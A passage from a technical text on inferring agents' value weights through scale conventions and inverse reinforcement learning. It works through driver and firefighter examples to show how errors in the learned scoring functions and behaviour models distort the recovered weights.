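where b is again the same for every attribute. Luce and Narens (1983) call the result an interval scale. Temperature in degrees Celsius is a familiar example, since its unit and zero point are arbitrary but the ratio of two differences is not.

An analyst can work out the size of differences from a ranking alone by using one attribute to measure another. Suppose a driver would accept a certain increase in fuel consumption to cut a trip from 60 minutes to 50, but not for any smaller cut. The analyst then starts from 50 minutes and finds how short the trip must become for the driver to just accept the same increase again. If the answer is 38 minutes, going from 60 to 50 is worth as much to the driver as going from 50 to 38. Repeating this produces a scale for time without the driver having to put a number on anything.

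The permitted changes have the same form as in Proposition 2, but here they apply to the products wᵢ · Aᵢ, which correspond to the terms uᵢ in the theorem. Ideal data on choices can therefore determine how much a shorter trip adds to the driver's total compared with a saving in fuel, but not how much of this is due to the weight and how much to the score. Separating them requires a convention or information from outside the choices.

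Real data contain a limited number of options, so even the products may remain uncertain, as they do after the driver's single choice between two routes. The classical result does not settle when the terms are unique for finite sets, so *Unique finite conjoint measurement* began studying that question.

Some comparisons between agents don't depend on the scale. Suppose one driver has a weight of 2 on efficiency and 1 on sustainability, and another has a weight of 1 on each. The first puts twice as much weight on efficiency relative to sustainability as the second does. Halving the sustainability scores changes the first driver's weights to 1 and 1 and the second's to 1 and 2, but the factor of two between the drivers stays the same. Statements about a single driver, such as that efficiency matters more to them than sustainability, do depend on the scale.

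### Ways of fixing the scale

Every convention sets a unit for each value, and the value's weight is proportional to that unit. The table shows how much the choice of unit matters for our driver, who takes the highway over the city route in every row.

| Convention | Unit of efficiency | Unit of sustainability | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 1 | 1 | 0.67 and 0.33 |
| Division by the worst route | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.68 and 0.32 |
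| The same, after adding a route with a fuel cost of 4 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 0.51 and 0.49 |
| Range between the two routes | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.43 and 0.57 |
| Anchors: times of 3 and 1, fuel costs of 4 and 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.57 and 0.43 |

In Roadworld, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues divided fuel, discomfort and time each by its total on the worst path for that value. A weight then measures how strongly an agent wants to avoid the worst possible trip on that value. The method is simple, and the weights don't depend on whether fuel is measured in litres or gallons. But they do depend on a path that perhaps nobody would take. In the table, adding one wasteful route changes "twice as important" to "about equally important". For the same reason, weights from two cities with different road networks would not be comparable.

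Bounded outputs, as in Firefighters, keep the reward for each step within a fixed range. If the rewards for every value fill that range, a value's weight measures the importance of going from the worst possible action to the best for that value. But a network may use only a small part of the range. Training on yes-or-no labels, however, would tend to push the scores for each value towards both ends, so a value on which the actions hardly differ could get as wide a range of scores as one on which they differ greatly.

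A more stable solution is to anchor the scale to fixed reference options. Monat describes a model that Bana e Costa and colleagues developed for a Portuguese electricity company to evaluate bids. In this model, a "neutral" level of each attribute scores 0 points and a "good" level scores 100, and bids can fall below 0 or above 100. A weight on such a scale is the importance of going from neutral to good, and it stays the same when new options arrive.

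Weights can be compared between people only if everyone uses the same anchors. When Monat asked 42 students and university staff for a terrible and an excellent price for a family car, the terrible prices ranged from $22,000 to $60,000 and the excellent ones from $10,000 to $22,000. To share a grounding, a group would have to agree on one pair of anchors for each value.

Monat combined these personal scales with plain statements of importance and compared the results with those from swing weights based on the narrow range covered by the cars on offer. Monat's method ranked the Accord first for all 42 people, and swing weights did so for 41. For six people, swing weights ranked the Cavalier above the Saturn, the third car in the test, which Monat's method never did. Monat counted these six as errors because the Saturn was better in everything except price, which differed by only $100. The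 test was designed to favour wide scales, since the cars cost nearly the same and people tend to care a lot about price.

Monat also questions using swing weights with wide scales, because this seems to correct for the range twice. It would do so only if the weighting question were about the range of the options on offer. If the question is about the step from one anchor to the other, the answer gives exactly what the weight is supposed to measure.

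The last approach is to ask about trade-offs between values. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a trade-off as how much must be gained on one objective to compensate for a loss on another, and identifies twelve mistakes people often make with them. In the standard procedure, an analyst would ask our driver what reduction in fuel cost, starting from 2.0, would be worth as much as cutting the travel time from 2.1 to 1.8. The driver would answer with a reduction to 1.4, three quarters of the way to 1.2. The weight for efficiency is therefore three quarters of the weight for sustainability, which again gives 0.43 and 0.57. This procedure derives the weights from a rate of exchange, without asking the driver to say how important each value is.

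The answers still depend on how the analyst sets up the questions. Sun and colleagues had 336 people make trade-offs between three attributes of apartments. The researchers suspected that people start from the worst level of the attribute they are adjusting and don't move far enough away from it, a form of anchoring bias. The weights would then depend on which attribute the analyst uses as the reference. The experiment confirmed a significant effect. The effect was smaller when the researchers used both the most and the least important attribute as references and looked for the weights that best fit both sets of answers.

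Trade-off questions can also set the units of a shared grounding. A panel could choose the units so that its own average trade-offs correspond to equal weights. A driver with weights of 2 on efficiency and 1 on sustainability would then value efficiency relative to sustainability twice as highly as the panel does. This gives the weights a clear meaning, but because answers to trade-off questions reflect the priorities of the people who give them, it also builds the panel's priorities into a grounding that is supposed to be independent of anyone's.

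## Inferring an agent's weights with the grounding held fixed

Once the alignment functions and their units are fixed, the only unknowns are the weights, one for each value. An algorithm can find them by starting from trial weights and repeatedly predicting how an agent with those weights would behave, comparing the prediction with the agent's recorded actions, and adjusting the weights to reduce the difference.

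### Choices between two options

The simplest record is a list of choices between two options. The Bradley-Terry formula, which so far has linked judgements about one value to its scores, can also link an agent's choices to weighted totals. For options a and b, let dᵢ = Aᵢ(a) − Aᵢ(b) be the difference between their scores on value i. The log-odds of choosing a, which is the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of b, is then

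log-odds(a over b) = (w₁ · d₁ + … + wₘ · dₘ) / T

T is a temperature, and a higher T makes the choices more random. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) uses this model to infer how much weight different users give to several scores for a language model's outputs. It notes that the true weights can be recovered only if people choose this way.

The formula is a logistic regression without an intercept. The score differences are the predictors, and each coefficient is a weight divided by T. Since the weights sum to 1, dividing each coefficient by the sum of the coefficients gives the corresponding weight.

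In the running example, the highway scores 0.3 lower than the city route on efficiency and 0.8 higher on sustainability. Suppose a driver takes the highway on 55% of trips, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.2. The coefficients β₁ for efficiency and β₂ for sustainability must then satisfy

−0.3 · β₁ + 0.8 · β₂ = 0.2

Coefficients of 2 and 1 satisfy this, but so do 0 and 0.25, which describe a driver who cares only about sustainability and chooses rather randomly. A second pair of routes can determine which coefficients are right if it offers a different trade-off. Suppose one route is better by 0.5 on efficiency and worse by 0.5 on sustainability, and the driver takes it 62% of the time. This adds the equation 0.5 · β₁ − 0.5 · β₂ = 0.5, and only 2 and 1 satisfy both equations. The weights are therefore 2/3 and 1/3, and T is 1/3. An observer who assumed that T was 1 would need only the first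 pair of routes, but would infer a weight of 0.55 on efficiency instead of 0.67.

The same method works when people pick one of several options. *FaST* (2025) applies it to people choosing among a language model's responses. It freezes the functions that score a response's features, so it only has to learn each user's weights.

If a driver always takes the highway, the regression has no best answer, because doubling all the coefficients would make the highway still more probable. The choices then only set limits on the weights, such as the earlier one that efficiency can have at most about 2.7 times the weight of sustainability.

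### From two routes to a road network

A road network contains too many possible trips to list. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) deals with this by making the probability of a whole trip proportional to exp(total). Trips with equal totals are equally likely, and trips with higher totals are exponentially more likely. Among all distributions over trips that match the agent's average scores, this one has the highest entropy, so it adds no preferences beyond those needed for the match.

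Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to neural networks. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues adapted their version for identifying value systems, with a network reduced to a single layer that has one weight per value. It works as follows:

1. The algorithm calculates μ(s, a), which is how often the agent takes action a in state s.
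2. It picks trial weights and uses them to combine the rewards for the separate values into one reward R(s, a).
3. It works out how good each action is, counting both its immediate reward and what can follow. If V(s′) is the worth of the next state, the worth of an action is Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + expected V(s′). The worth of a state is V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summed over the actions available there. Since V appears on both sides, the algorithm repeats the calculation until the numbers settle. The agent with the trial weights takes action a with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).
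4. Starting from the initial states, it follows these probabilities forwards to find μ̂(s, a), the visits that the trial weights imply.
5. It adjusts every weight with the formula below and returns to step 2 with the new weights.

wᵢ ← wᵢ − λ · Σ (μ̂(s, a) − μ(s, a)) · Rᵢ(s, a)

The sum runs over all states and actions, and λ is a small step size. The sum equals the average score on value i under the trial weights minus the agent's own average. If the agent scores higher on sustainability than the trial weights imply, the weight on sustainability goes up.

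Consider one step for our driver, who always takes the highway, with trial weights of 0.5 and 0.5. The totals are −1.9 for the city and −1.65 for the highway, so the model expects the driver to take the highway with probability 0.56 and the city route with probability 0.44. The model therefore has 0.44 too many visits to the city route and 0.44 too few to the highway. The sums for the two values are

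efficiency: 0.44 · (−1.8) − 0.44 · (−2.1) = 0.13

sustainability: 0.44 · (−2.0) − 0.44 · (−1.2) = −0.35

With λ = 0.1, the weight on efficiency falls to 0.487 and the weight on sustainability rises to 0.535. The probability of the highway increases from 0.562 to 0.570. With only two trajectories to choose from, logistic regression makes the same adjustment.

The step improved the prediction but moved the weights further from the driver's true ones, which are 0.67 and 0.33. More steps would continue in the same direction, because extra weight on sustainability always makes the highway more likely. The algorithm is working as designed, since it is meant to reproduce behaviour, and one repeated choice is compatible with a wide range of weights.

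Ziebart and colleagues called recovering an agent's exact weights an ill-posed problem. Their method instead guarantees how well the learned behaviour performs. If the learned behaviour has the same average score as the agent's on every value, the weighted sum of those averages is also the same, whatever the true weights are. The learned behaviour is therefore as good as the agent's by the agent's own standards, even when the learned weights are wrong.

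The inferred weights also depend on the form of randomness the observer assumes in the agent's choices. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch. Their model gives each route a probability of one third. A common alternative applies the exponential rule separately at each junction, scoring each option only by the best route onwards, so it gives the separate route a probability of one half and the other two one quarter each. An observer using the wrong model would mistake an effect of the road layout for a preference.

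### Results with an accurate grounding

In Firefighters, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues simulated six agents, whose weight on professionalism ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. With the true reward functions as the grounding, the algorithm recovered all the weights to three decimal places. (The learned grounding gave almost the same weights.)

These conditions were favourable because the agents chose their actions with the same exponential rule that the algorithm assumes, so the frequencies of their actions reflected how strongly they preferred one to another. The two values also often conflict in this environment. As the weight on professionalism rose from 0 to 1, the agents' average score for professionalism rose from 4.26 to 4.89, and their average for proximity fell from 3.51 to 2.91.

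The researchers simulated ten agents in Roadworld and used the learned grounding, which was almost identical to the true one. The algorithm reproduced every agent's routes from all starting points, except for ties between equally good routes, but it often learned the wrong weights. The table shows six of the agents, with weights in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency. The learned weights are averages over ten runs.

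| True weights | Learned weights | Preferences predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0, 0.67 | 0.409, 0.017, 0.574 | 98.1% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.009, 0.982, 0.009 | 99.8% |

The agent in the top row gives sustainability no weight, but the algorithm assigned it 0.148 and put the weight on efficiency at 0.447 instead of 0.67. Someone reading the learned weights would wrongly conclude that this agent cares somewhat about the environment. The grounding was practically perfect, so it can't have caused these errors. Any study of how errors in a grounding affect the weights therefore has to allow for weight errors of this size even when the grounding is accurate.

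The algorithm reproduced all of this agent's routes but only 95% of its preferences, because the preference test again used random pairs of trips, while the routes only show which trip is best. The ranking of the other trips matters when circumstances change. If a road closes, for example, the driver has to take another route, and the learned weights may favour the wrong one.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that identifying a reward function uniquely is often unnecessary, because all the candidates may lead to the same outcome in a given application. This holds for an app that recommends routes on the same roads to the same destination. But an app that tells drivers what they care about, or compares one driver's values with another's, needs the correct weights.

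### Why several weightings explain the same routes

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute the errors to a correlation between sustainability and efficiency. Roads that allow higher speeds also tend to require less fuel, so both values usually favour the same roads. Extra weight on one value can therefore make up for missing weight on the other.

Imagine two routes, P and Q. Compared with Q, route P is better by 0.5 on sustainability and by 0.6 on efficiency, but worse by 0.8 on comfort. A driver takes P if

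0.5 · w(sustainability) + 0.6 · w(efficiency) > 0.8 · w(comfort)

With a weight of 0.33 on comfort, the right-hand side is 0.26. The left-hand side is 0.40 if all the remaining weight is on efficiency and 0.34 if it is all on sustainability, so the driver takes P either way. Drivers with less than 0.38 on comfort always take P, and those with more than 0.43 always take Q. How they divide the rest between sustainability and efficiency affects the choice only when the weight on comfort is between 0.38 and 0.43. The choice is therefore good evidence about the weight on comfort but gives almost no information about the separate weights on the other two values.

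The Roadworld results fit this pattern. For all ten agents, the combined weight on sustainability and efficiency was within 0.08 of the truth, although the weight on efficiency alone was off by as much as 0.22. Dividing the weight differently between the two also made little difference to the simulated behaviour. Agents with weights of (0, 0.33, 0.67) and (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) had almost identical average scores on all three values: −6.798 and −6.796 for sustainability, −8.991 and −8.993 for comfort, and −4.819 for efficiency in both cases.

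Correlation is probably only part of the explanation. Across the six types of road, counting each type once, the correlation between fuel and time per unit of length is only about 0.3. But fuel and time both also increase with the length of the road, so a long detour tends to be worse on both values.

The Roadworld agents also always took the best route, unlike the agents in Firefighters, so each route an agent rejects gives only an inequality, like the one for P and Q. Together, the inequalities leave a region of possible weights. Once the learned routes match the agent's, the difference in visits is zero and the algorithm stops adjusting the weights. Where it stops within the region depends on its starting weights and step size, which are unrelated to the agent.

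### Choices that would separate the values

To find out how an agent divides its weight between sustainability and efficiency, an observer needs choices where the two values conflict. The road types in Roadworld make it possible to construct some. Per unit of length, they have these costs:

| Road type | Fuel | Discomfort | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residential | 20 | 1 | 66.67 |
| Living street | 25 | 1 | 66.67 |
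| Unclassified | 20 | 1 | 25 |

Residential roads and living streets differ only in fuel. A driver choosing between equal lengths of the two has a reason to prefer the residential road if they give sustainability any weight, and no reason to prefer either if they give it none. Repeated choices like this would help identify the agent in the top row of the results, but they wouldn't measure how large a positive weight is.

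To infer how a driver weighs fuel against time, the observer can combine road types. One kilometre of living street followed by one kilometre of unclassified road costs 45 in fuel and about 92 in time. Two kilometres of residential road cost 40 in fuel and about 133 in time. Discomfort is 2 on both routes, so the choice depends only on whether saving 5 units of fuel is worth about 42 units of time. Lengthening the living street to five kilometres and the residential road to six raises the fuel saving to 25 and leaves the time difference unchanged. The observer can infer the ratio of the two weights from the length at which the driver switches to the residential road.

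An observer can choose each question in light of the previous answers. Our driver's choice of the highway over the city route showed that the weight ratio of efficiency to sustainability is below 2.7, and asking about those two routes again would add nothing. A sensible next question would test whether the ratio is above 1.5, for example by offering two routes where one is 0.4 better on efficiency but 0.6 worse on sustainability. The driver, whose ratio is 2, would take the more efficient route, so the observer would learn that the ratio is between 1.5 and 2.7.

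*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) automates this kind of search by using the uncertainty about a user's weights to select the next pair of responses to show. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), which deals with preferences about how a robot moves, keeps a probability distribution over the possible weights and updates it after every choice.

When asking questions isn't possible, observing the agent in other surroundings may help. Ziebart and colleagues learned a single set of weights from taxi trips to many destinations, each with different alternatives for the driver. The Roadworld agents all drove to the same destination, so trips to other destinations could have narrowed the range of weights.

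*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) shows when a second environment is enough to determine the reward function. It builds on *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), which studied two agents who share a reward function but face different dynamics or discount future rewards at different rates. For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, the 2022 paper gives a condition on the rank of a matrix built from the two environments and the features. If this condition holds, the behaviour determines the reward function, except possibly for an added constant. The features must be linearly independent, which rules out perfectly correlated values.

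The theorem assumes that the observer knows the agents' exact choice probabilities. For agents that always take the best route, as in Roadworld, a new environment adds inequalities and shrinks the region of possible weights, but may not reduce it to a point. Some preferences also do not affect behaviour. For example, if every route is equally sunny, a driver's trips cannot reveal how much the driver values sunshine.

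### What a limited record would add

All these results come from unusually complete data. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' procedure, Algorithm 2, can take observed trajectories as input, but in the experiments they calculated the visits directly from each agent's policy, which is equivalent to observing an unlimited number of trips.

With a limited record, the observed frequencies would differ from the true ones by chance. A driver who takes the highway on 55% of trips in the long run might easily take it on only four of ten trips. Telling 55% from an even split with reasonable confidence takes about 400 trips. For a driver with T = 1/3, this is the difference between a weight of 0.67 on efficiency and one of 0.73.

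The Firefighters results allow a similar estimate. Average professionalism over 1,000 simulated trajectories varied by around 0.04 between repetitions, and it changed by about 0.13 when an agent's weight shifted by 0.2. Chance variation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trajectories, so with only ten it would be ten times larger, around 0.4. That is more than half the difference in average professionalism between an agent who cares only about professionalism and one who cares only about proximity.

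Correlated values make an agent's weights even harder to infer. In a linear regression, a correlation of 0.95 between two predictors multiplies the variance of their coefficients by about ten, and the effect in logistic regression is similar. Inferring the weights may therefore require a very long record of choices, even when those choices are random enough to reveal the weights in principle.

For agents that always take the best route, the problem is situations missing from the record, not chance. In Roadworld, one trip from every starting point would show the full policy, apart from ties. A real driver mostly travels between a few places, so the record would show fewer rejected alternatives and more weights would be consistent with it.

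Ziebart and colleagues used real GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, collected over 12 weeks. They fitted a single set of weights for all the drivers together, using about 1,850 trips. On other trips, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72% for a model that always predicted the fastest route. This is a useful improvement, but far from the perfect match in Roadworld.

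More trips reduce errors due to chance, but they don't help distinguish between weights that imply the same behaviour everywhere the agent drives. An algorithm that reports a range of plausible weights, as the Bayesian method in *The Missing Coefficients* can, would at least show this uncertainty. For the Roadworld agent that ignores sustainability, the true weights, the learned weights and any mixture of the two each explain all the routes. The range should therefore cover at least 0 to 0.15 for sustainability and 0.45 to 0.67 for efficiency.

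## How an error in the grounding changes the inferred weights

The algorithm that infers an agent's weights assumes the grounding is correct, so when the grounding contains an error, it adjusts the weights to make the predicted choices fit the recorded ones as closely as possible. With some errors, the fit is perfect even though the weights are badly wrong. Other errors make both the weights and the predictions inaccurate. The examples below assume that the units of the scores are right.

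### A constant added to every step

A learned reward function may overestimate the reward by the same amount, k, at every step. This is harmless in Firefighters because every trajectory has 50 steps.

Suppose the city route through a road network has three stretches and the highway route has six, and the learned efficiency reward is 0.1 too high on each stretch. The city route's efficiency score rises from −1.8 to −1.5, and the highway's rises from −2.1 to −1.5. A driver who weights efficiency four times as heavily as sustainability takes the city route. Under the learned scores, however, the routes tie on efficiency and the highway is better on sustainability, so the driver's choice fits those scores only if sustainability has zero weight.

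When the algorithm has many routes to fit, it can cancel the error with another value whose scores also depend on the number of stretches. Suppose every stretch has a fuel cost of 0.2. The surplus of 0.1 per stretch is then half the fuel cost. For a driver with weights of 0.6 on efficiency and 0.4 on sustainability, the algorithm cancels the surplus by adding 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.3 to the weight on sustainability. After normalization, the weights are 0.46 on efficiency and 0.54 on sustainability, so the driver seems to care more about sustainability than about efficiency.

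This error can easily arise if experts only compare trips with the same number of stretches, because k then has no effect on any comparison. Exact labels for trips of different lengths would expose it, since Proposition 1 allows only a single constant for all trips. The Roadworld network also had no constant term, so the error could not occur there.

A grounding error that varies from step to step can also be harmless. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ to every state and adds γ · Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step. Here γ is the discount rate, by which an agent multiplies a reward for each step it lies in the future. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the additions along a trip sum to Φ(last state) − Φ(first state). This sum is the same for all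 trips between the same two places, so a grounding distorted in this way can be far off on every stretch and still lead to the right weights.

### One value leaking into another

Experts who compare routes on efficiency may also be thinking of the cost of fuel. The learned efficiency score then contains some sustainability:

Â₁ = A₁ + c · A₂

The driver's true total is w₁ · A₁ + w₂ · A₂. Because A₁ equals Â₁ − c · A₂, the same total in terms of the learned scores is

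w₁ · Â₁ + (w₂ − c · w₁) · A₂

The efficiency score already includes part of the driver's interest in fuel, so the algorithm subtracts that part from the weight on sustainability. With true weights of 0.6 on efficiency and 0.4 on sustainability, and c = 0.5, it infers weights of 0.6 and 0.1, which normalize to 0.86 and 0.14.

| Route | True efficiency | Learned efficiency | Sustainability | True total at 0.6 and 0.4 | Learned total at 0.6 and 0.1 |
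|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | −1.8 | −2.8 | −2.0 | −1.88 | −1.88 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −2.7 | −1.2 | −1.74 | −1.74 |

The totals are identical, so no amount of data on this driver's choices would reveal the mistake. The mistake would matter if an engineer later corrected the efficiency score but kept the old weights. With weights of 0.86 and 0.14 and the correct scores, the city route totals −1.83 and the highway −1.97, and the app would recommend the wrong route.

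The same reasoning works for any number of values. Let M be the matrix that turns the true scores into the learned ones, so that Â = M · A. The inferred weights ŵ have to satisfy ŵ · (M · A) = w · A for every option, which gives

ŵ = (M⁻¹)ᵀ · w

The inferred weights are the true weights multiplied by the inverse transpose of M. For a scale error, M is diagonal. If M has no inverse, the learned scores for one value are a linear combination of the learned scores for the others, so choices can't determine the weights.

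Leaks often go both ways, so that each value's score includes part of the other. For example, people who like a route may rate it higher on every value, which psychologists call a halo effect. If each of the two scores includes half of the other, the rule turns weights of 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.8 and 0.2, which makes a mild preference for efficiency look strong.

A weight can also come out negative. In the one-way case this happens when c is greater than w₂/w₁, which is 0.67 for our driver. With c = 0.8, the weight on sustainability would be 0.4 − 0.48 = −0.08. The formulation doesn't allow negative weights, so the algorithm stops at zero, and the predictions become less accurate too. For example, if one route is better by 0.75 on efficiency and the other by 1 on sustainability, the driver takes the more efficient one, because 0.6 · 0.75 is more than 0.4 · 1. The model predicts the other, because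 sustainability adds 0.8 to that route's efficiency score, which is more than 0.75. The inferred weights therefore suggest that the driver ignores sustainability, even though the predictions overstate how much the driver cares about it.

A one-way leak preserves some of the comparisons between drivers. It lowers every driver's ratio w₂/w₁ by c. With c = 0.5, our driver's ratio falls from 0.67 to 0.17, and the ratio of a driver with equal weights falls from 1 to 0.5. The drivers stay in the same order, except that those whose ratios were below 0.5 all end up at zero and become indistinguishable.

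### Random errors in the scores

Errors can also be unsystematic, for example when a network overfits a small set of comparisons. Statisticians call this problem errors in variables. Its effect on the weights is easiest to calculate for a least-squares fit, in which an observer knows each option's total for the agent and looks for the weights that best reproduce those totals. Logistic regression on choices behaves in broadly the same way.

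Let Σ be the matrix of variances and covariances of the true scores, and N the same matrix for the errors. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, a large sample gives

ŵ = (Σ + N)⁻¹ · Σ · w

For uncorrelated values, noise in the scores multiplies each inferred weight by score variance/(score variance + noise variance). If both scores have variance 1 and noise of variance 0.5, both weights shrink by a third. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.4 and 0.27, and normalization restores 0.6 and 0.4. Equal noise in this case only makes the agent's choices look more erratic.

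Noise in one score alone does shift the weights. If an agent weights two uncorrelated values equally and only the first score is noisy, the inferred weights are 40:60. If the values have a correlation of 0.6, the calculation is

- Σ · w = (0.8, 0.8)
- Σ + N has 1.5 and 1 on its diagonal and 0.6 elsewhere
- ŵ = (0.28, 0.63), which is about 31:69 after normalization

The shift is larger because the second score also partly measures the first value, without noise, so the fit uses it as a substitute.

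When values are correlated, even equal noise in their scores distorts the inferred weights. With the same correlation and noise of variance 0.5 in both scores, true weights of 80:20 are inferred as about 68:32, and an agent who cares only about the first value appears to give the second a weight of 0.21. This noise makes agents look more moderate and more alike than they are, whereas the halo effect exaggerates their priorities.

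These formulas would overstate the error in the inferred weights for a network whose errors come from a lack of information. Where the features contain little information, a well-trained network predicts close to the average, so its scores vary less than the true ones. In the ideal case, its errors are unrelated to all the learned scores, and a least-squares fit recovers the correct weights. Overfitting produces errors closer to those in the formulas.

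### A feature the grounding lacks

Suppose a driver's comfort depends equally on a smooth ride and on quiet, but the data describe only smoothness. The driver gives comfort a weight of 0.6 and sustainability a weight of 0.4. If routes that save fuel also tend to be quieter, the driver's choice of quiet routes will look like concern for the environment. If quiet rises by an average of a third of a point for each point of sustainability, and neither is related to smoothness, the algorithm adds 0.6 · 1/3 = 0.2 to the weight on sustainability, so the two values seem equally important.

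The result would be different if the comfort network also received fuel consumption as an input. Experts who notice noise would rate the quieter, fuel-saving routes as more comfortable, so the network would learn to use fuel consumption as a proxy for noise. The inferred weights would then be correct, at 0.6 and 0.4. But this works only on roads where quiet and low fuel use go together, so the comfort score itself might be wrong in another city.

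*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) studies how much worse a learner can do when it is missing features. The teacher's reward is a weighted sum of features, and a learner who sees only some of them, or combinations of them, tries to imitate the teacher. In one example, five cells in a row have rewards that increase from −1 on the left to 1 on the right. The best policy is to go to the right end and move back and forth between the last two cells. If the learner can see only whether the agent is in the middle cell, the opposite policy, which goes to the left end, looks identical.

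The teaching risk is the length of the part of the true weight vector that lies in directions the learner can't see, after scaling the whole vector to length 1. In the example with the cells it is 1, the maximum. Our driver effectively has weights of 0.6 on smoothness, 0.6 on quiet and 0.4 on sustainability, so an observer who can't see quiet has a teaching risk of 0.6/0.94 = 0.64. If the learner matches the teacher on everything it can see, the loss in true reward is at most the teaching risk times the distance between the two policies' average feature totals.

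Haug and colleagues also prove that whenever the teaching risk is above zero, the teacher's best policy looks suboptimal under every reward function the learner can express. A perfectly consistent driver would appear to make mistakes. The proof assumes that the set of achievable feature averages has a smooth boundary, but in a finite road network this set has corners, and the best policy at a corner can remain the best under slightly different rewards. A missing feature can therefore go unnoticed if it rarely changes which route is best.

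The proposed remedy is for the teacher to reveal features one at a time, starting with the one that reduces the risk most. To do this, the teacher has to know the true weights, which an outside observer doesn't know. In practice, researchers would have to ask people which things they care about are missing from the data.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) looks for signs of a missing feature in the person's behaviour. In one scenario, a person pushes a robot arm to make it carry cups closer to the table, but the robot's features don't include distance to the table. An ordinary algorithm would still pick the least bad explanation. The paper's algorithm infers the weights and the person's apparent consistency together, where consistency is the inverse of the temperature T.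 If even the best explanation requires the person to be acting almost at random, the features are probably inadequate.

Bobu and colleagues tested this on motion planning with few features, using demonstrations and physical corrections of a robot arm. They acknowledge that the method can mistake a missing feature for slight noise in the person's behavior, particularly when the model is flexible enough to explain each action on its own. More varied data help, because eventually no single set of weights can explain all the data.

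Repeating a question would also help. A driver who chooses at random will sometimes answer differently when offered the same two routes again. If the answers stay the same but the model can't predict them, a feature is more likely to be missing.

### Firefighters with the true and the learned grounding

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on two-stage learning. They inferred the weights of the same six simulated firefighters twice, first with the true reward functions and then with the learned ones. The true reward functions gave the correct weights. The table shows the weights inferred with the learned reward functions, listing the weight on professionalism first.

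| True weights | Inferred weights | Preferences predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0.001, 1.000 | 99.2% |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.201, 0.800 | 99.5% |
| 0.4, 0.6 | 0.401, 0.601 | 99.3% |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.601, 0.401 | 99.6% |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.800, 0.201 | 99.4% |
| 1, 0 | 1.000, 0.002 | 99.4% |

No weight is off by more than 0.002. The few wrong predictions come from the grounding, because accuracy was practically 100% with the true reward functions. (The researchers treated two trajectories as equally good if their totals were within 0.04 of each other, which affected fewer than 7% of the pairs.)

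These encouraging results come from a mild test, whose design excluded most of the errors described above. Equal-length trajectories ruled out harmful constants, exact labels ruled out most random errors, and the known range of the rewards ruled out errors of scale. The labels for each value depended only on that value's true reward function, so the other value could not affect them. No relevant feature was missing, and in the second stage the algorithm used the agents' exact policies.

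The experiment therefore shows that very small errors in a grounding cause very small errors in the weights, at least when the two values often conflict. It can't show the effect of larger errors, because the two groundings hardly differed. A more demanding test would corrupt the true reward functions, for instance by mixing a tenth, a quarter or a half of proximity into professionalism, and compare the inferred weights with those the matrix rule predicts.

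The researchers also measured how closely the learned policies match the original ones. They took the absolute difference between the two policies' expected numbers of visits to each state-action pair, then averaged it over all pairs. With the learned grounding, this average ended below 0.005 for all six agents.

Whether 0.005 is small depends on what the visits add up to. The procedure that the study adopted from Wulfmeier and colleagues sums the visits over all time steps, and the software library imitation similarly records the expected number of visits to each state. On that basis, the visits total 50, one for each step. With 400 states and five actions, there are 2,000 pairs, so the average is 0.025 visits per pair. An error of 0.005 would be a fifth of this average and would mean that about five of the 50 steps were in the wrong place, since each misplaced step counts twice, once where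 it is missing and once where it is extra.

If the visits had instead been scaled to sum to 1, the bound would be uninformative, because even two completely different policies could differ by only 0.001 on average.

The actual error is probably well below the bound. The graph of these errors rounds the final values to two decimal places, so anything under 0.005 appears as zero. The learned policies' average scores for professionalism and proximity were also within about 0.02 of the originals. The visitation error supports the other results but adds little to them.

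### Errors in the model of behaviour

Even with a perfect grounding, the second stage can go wrong if agents don't choose in the way the algorithm assumes. Skalse and Abate examined how sensitive inverse reinforcement learning is to such mistakes. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies identically, to 1, when the rankings are exactly opposite. If the assumed discount rate is wrong by any amount, an error below 0.5 in the inferred reward can't be guaranteed. The same is true if the observer is slightly wrong about where actions lead.

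Potential shaping explains the result for discount rates. An observer who assumes a rate of 0.99 can add 0.99 · Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to any reward function without changing the behaviour it predicts. If the agent's real rate is 0.98, the addition is no longer neutral, because it includes an extra reward of 0.01 · Φ(next state). Nothing in the data limits Φ. If Φ were 1,000 in some state, the observer could wrongly credit the agent with a reward of 10 for going there.

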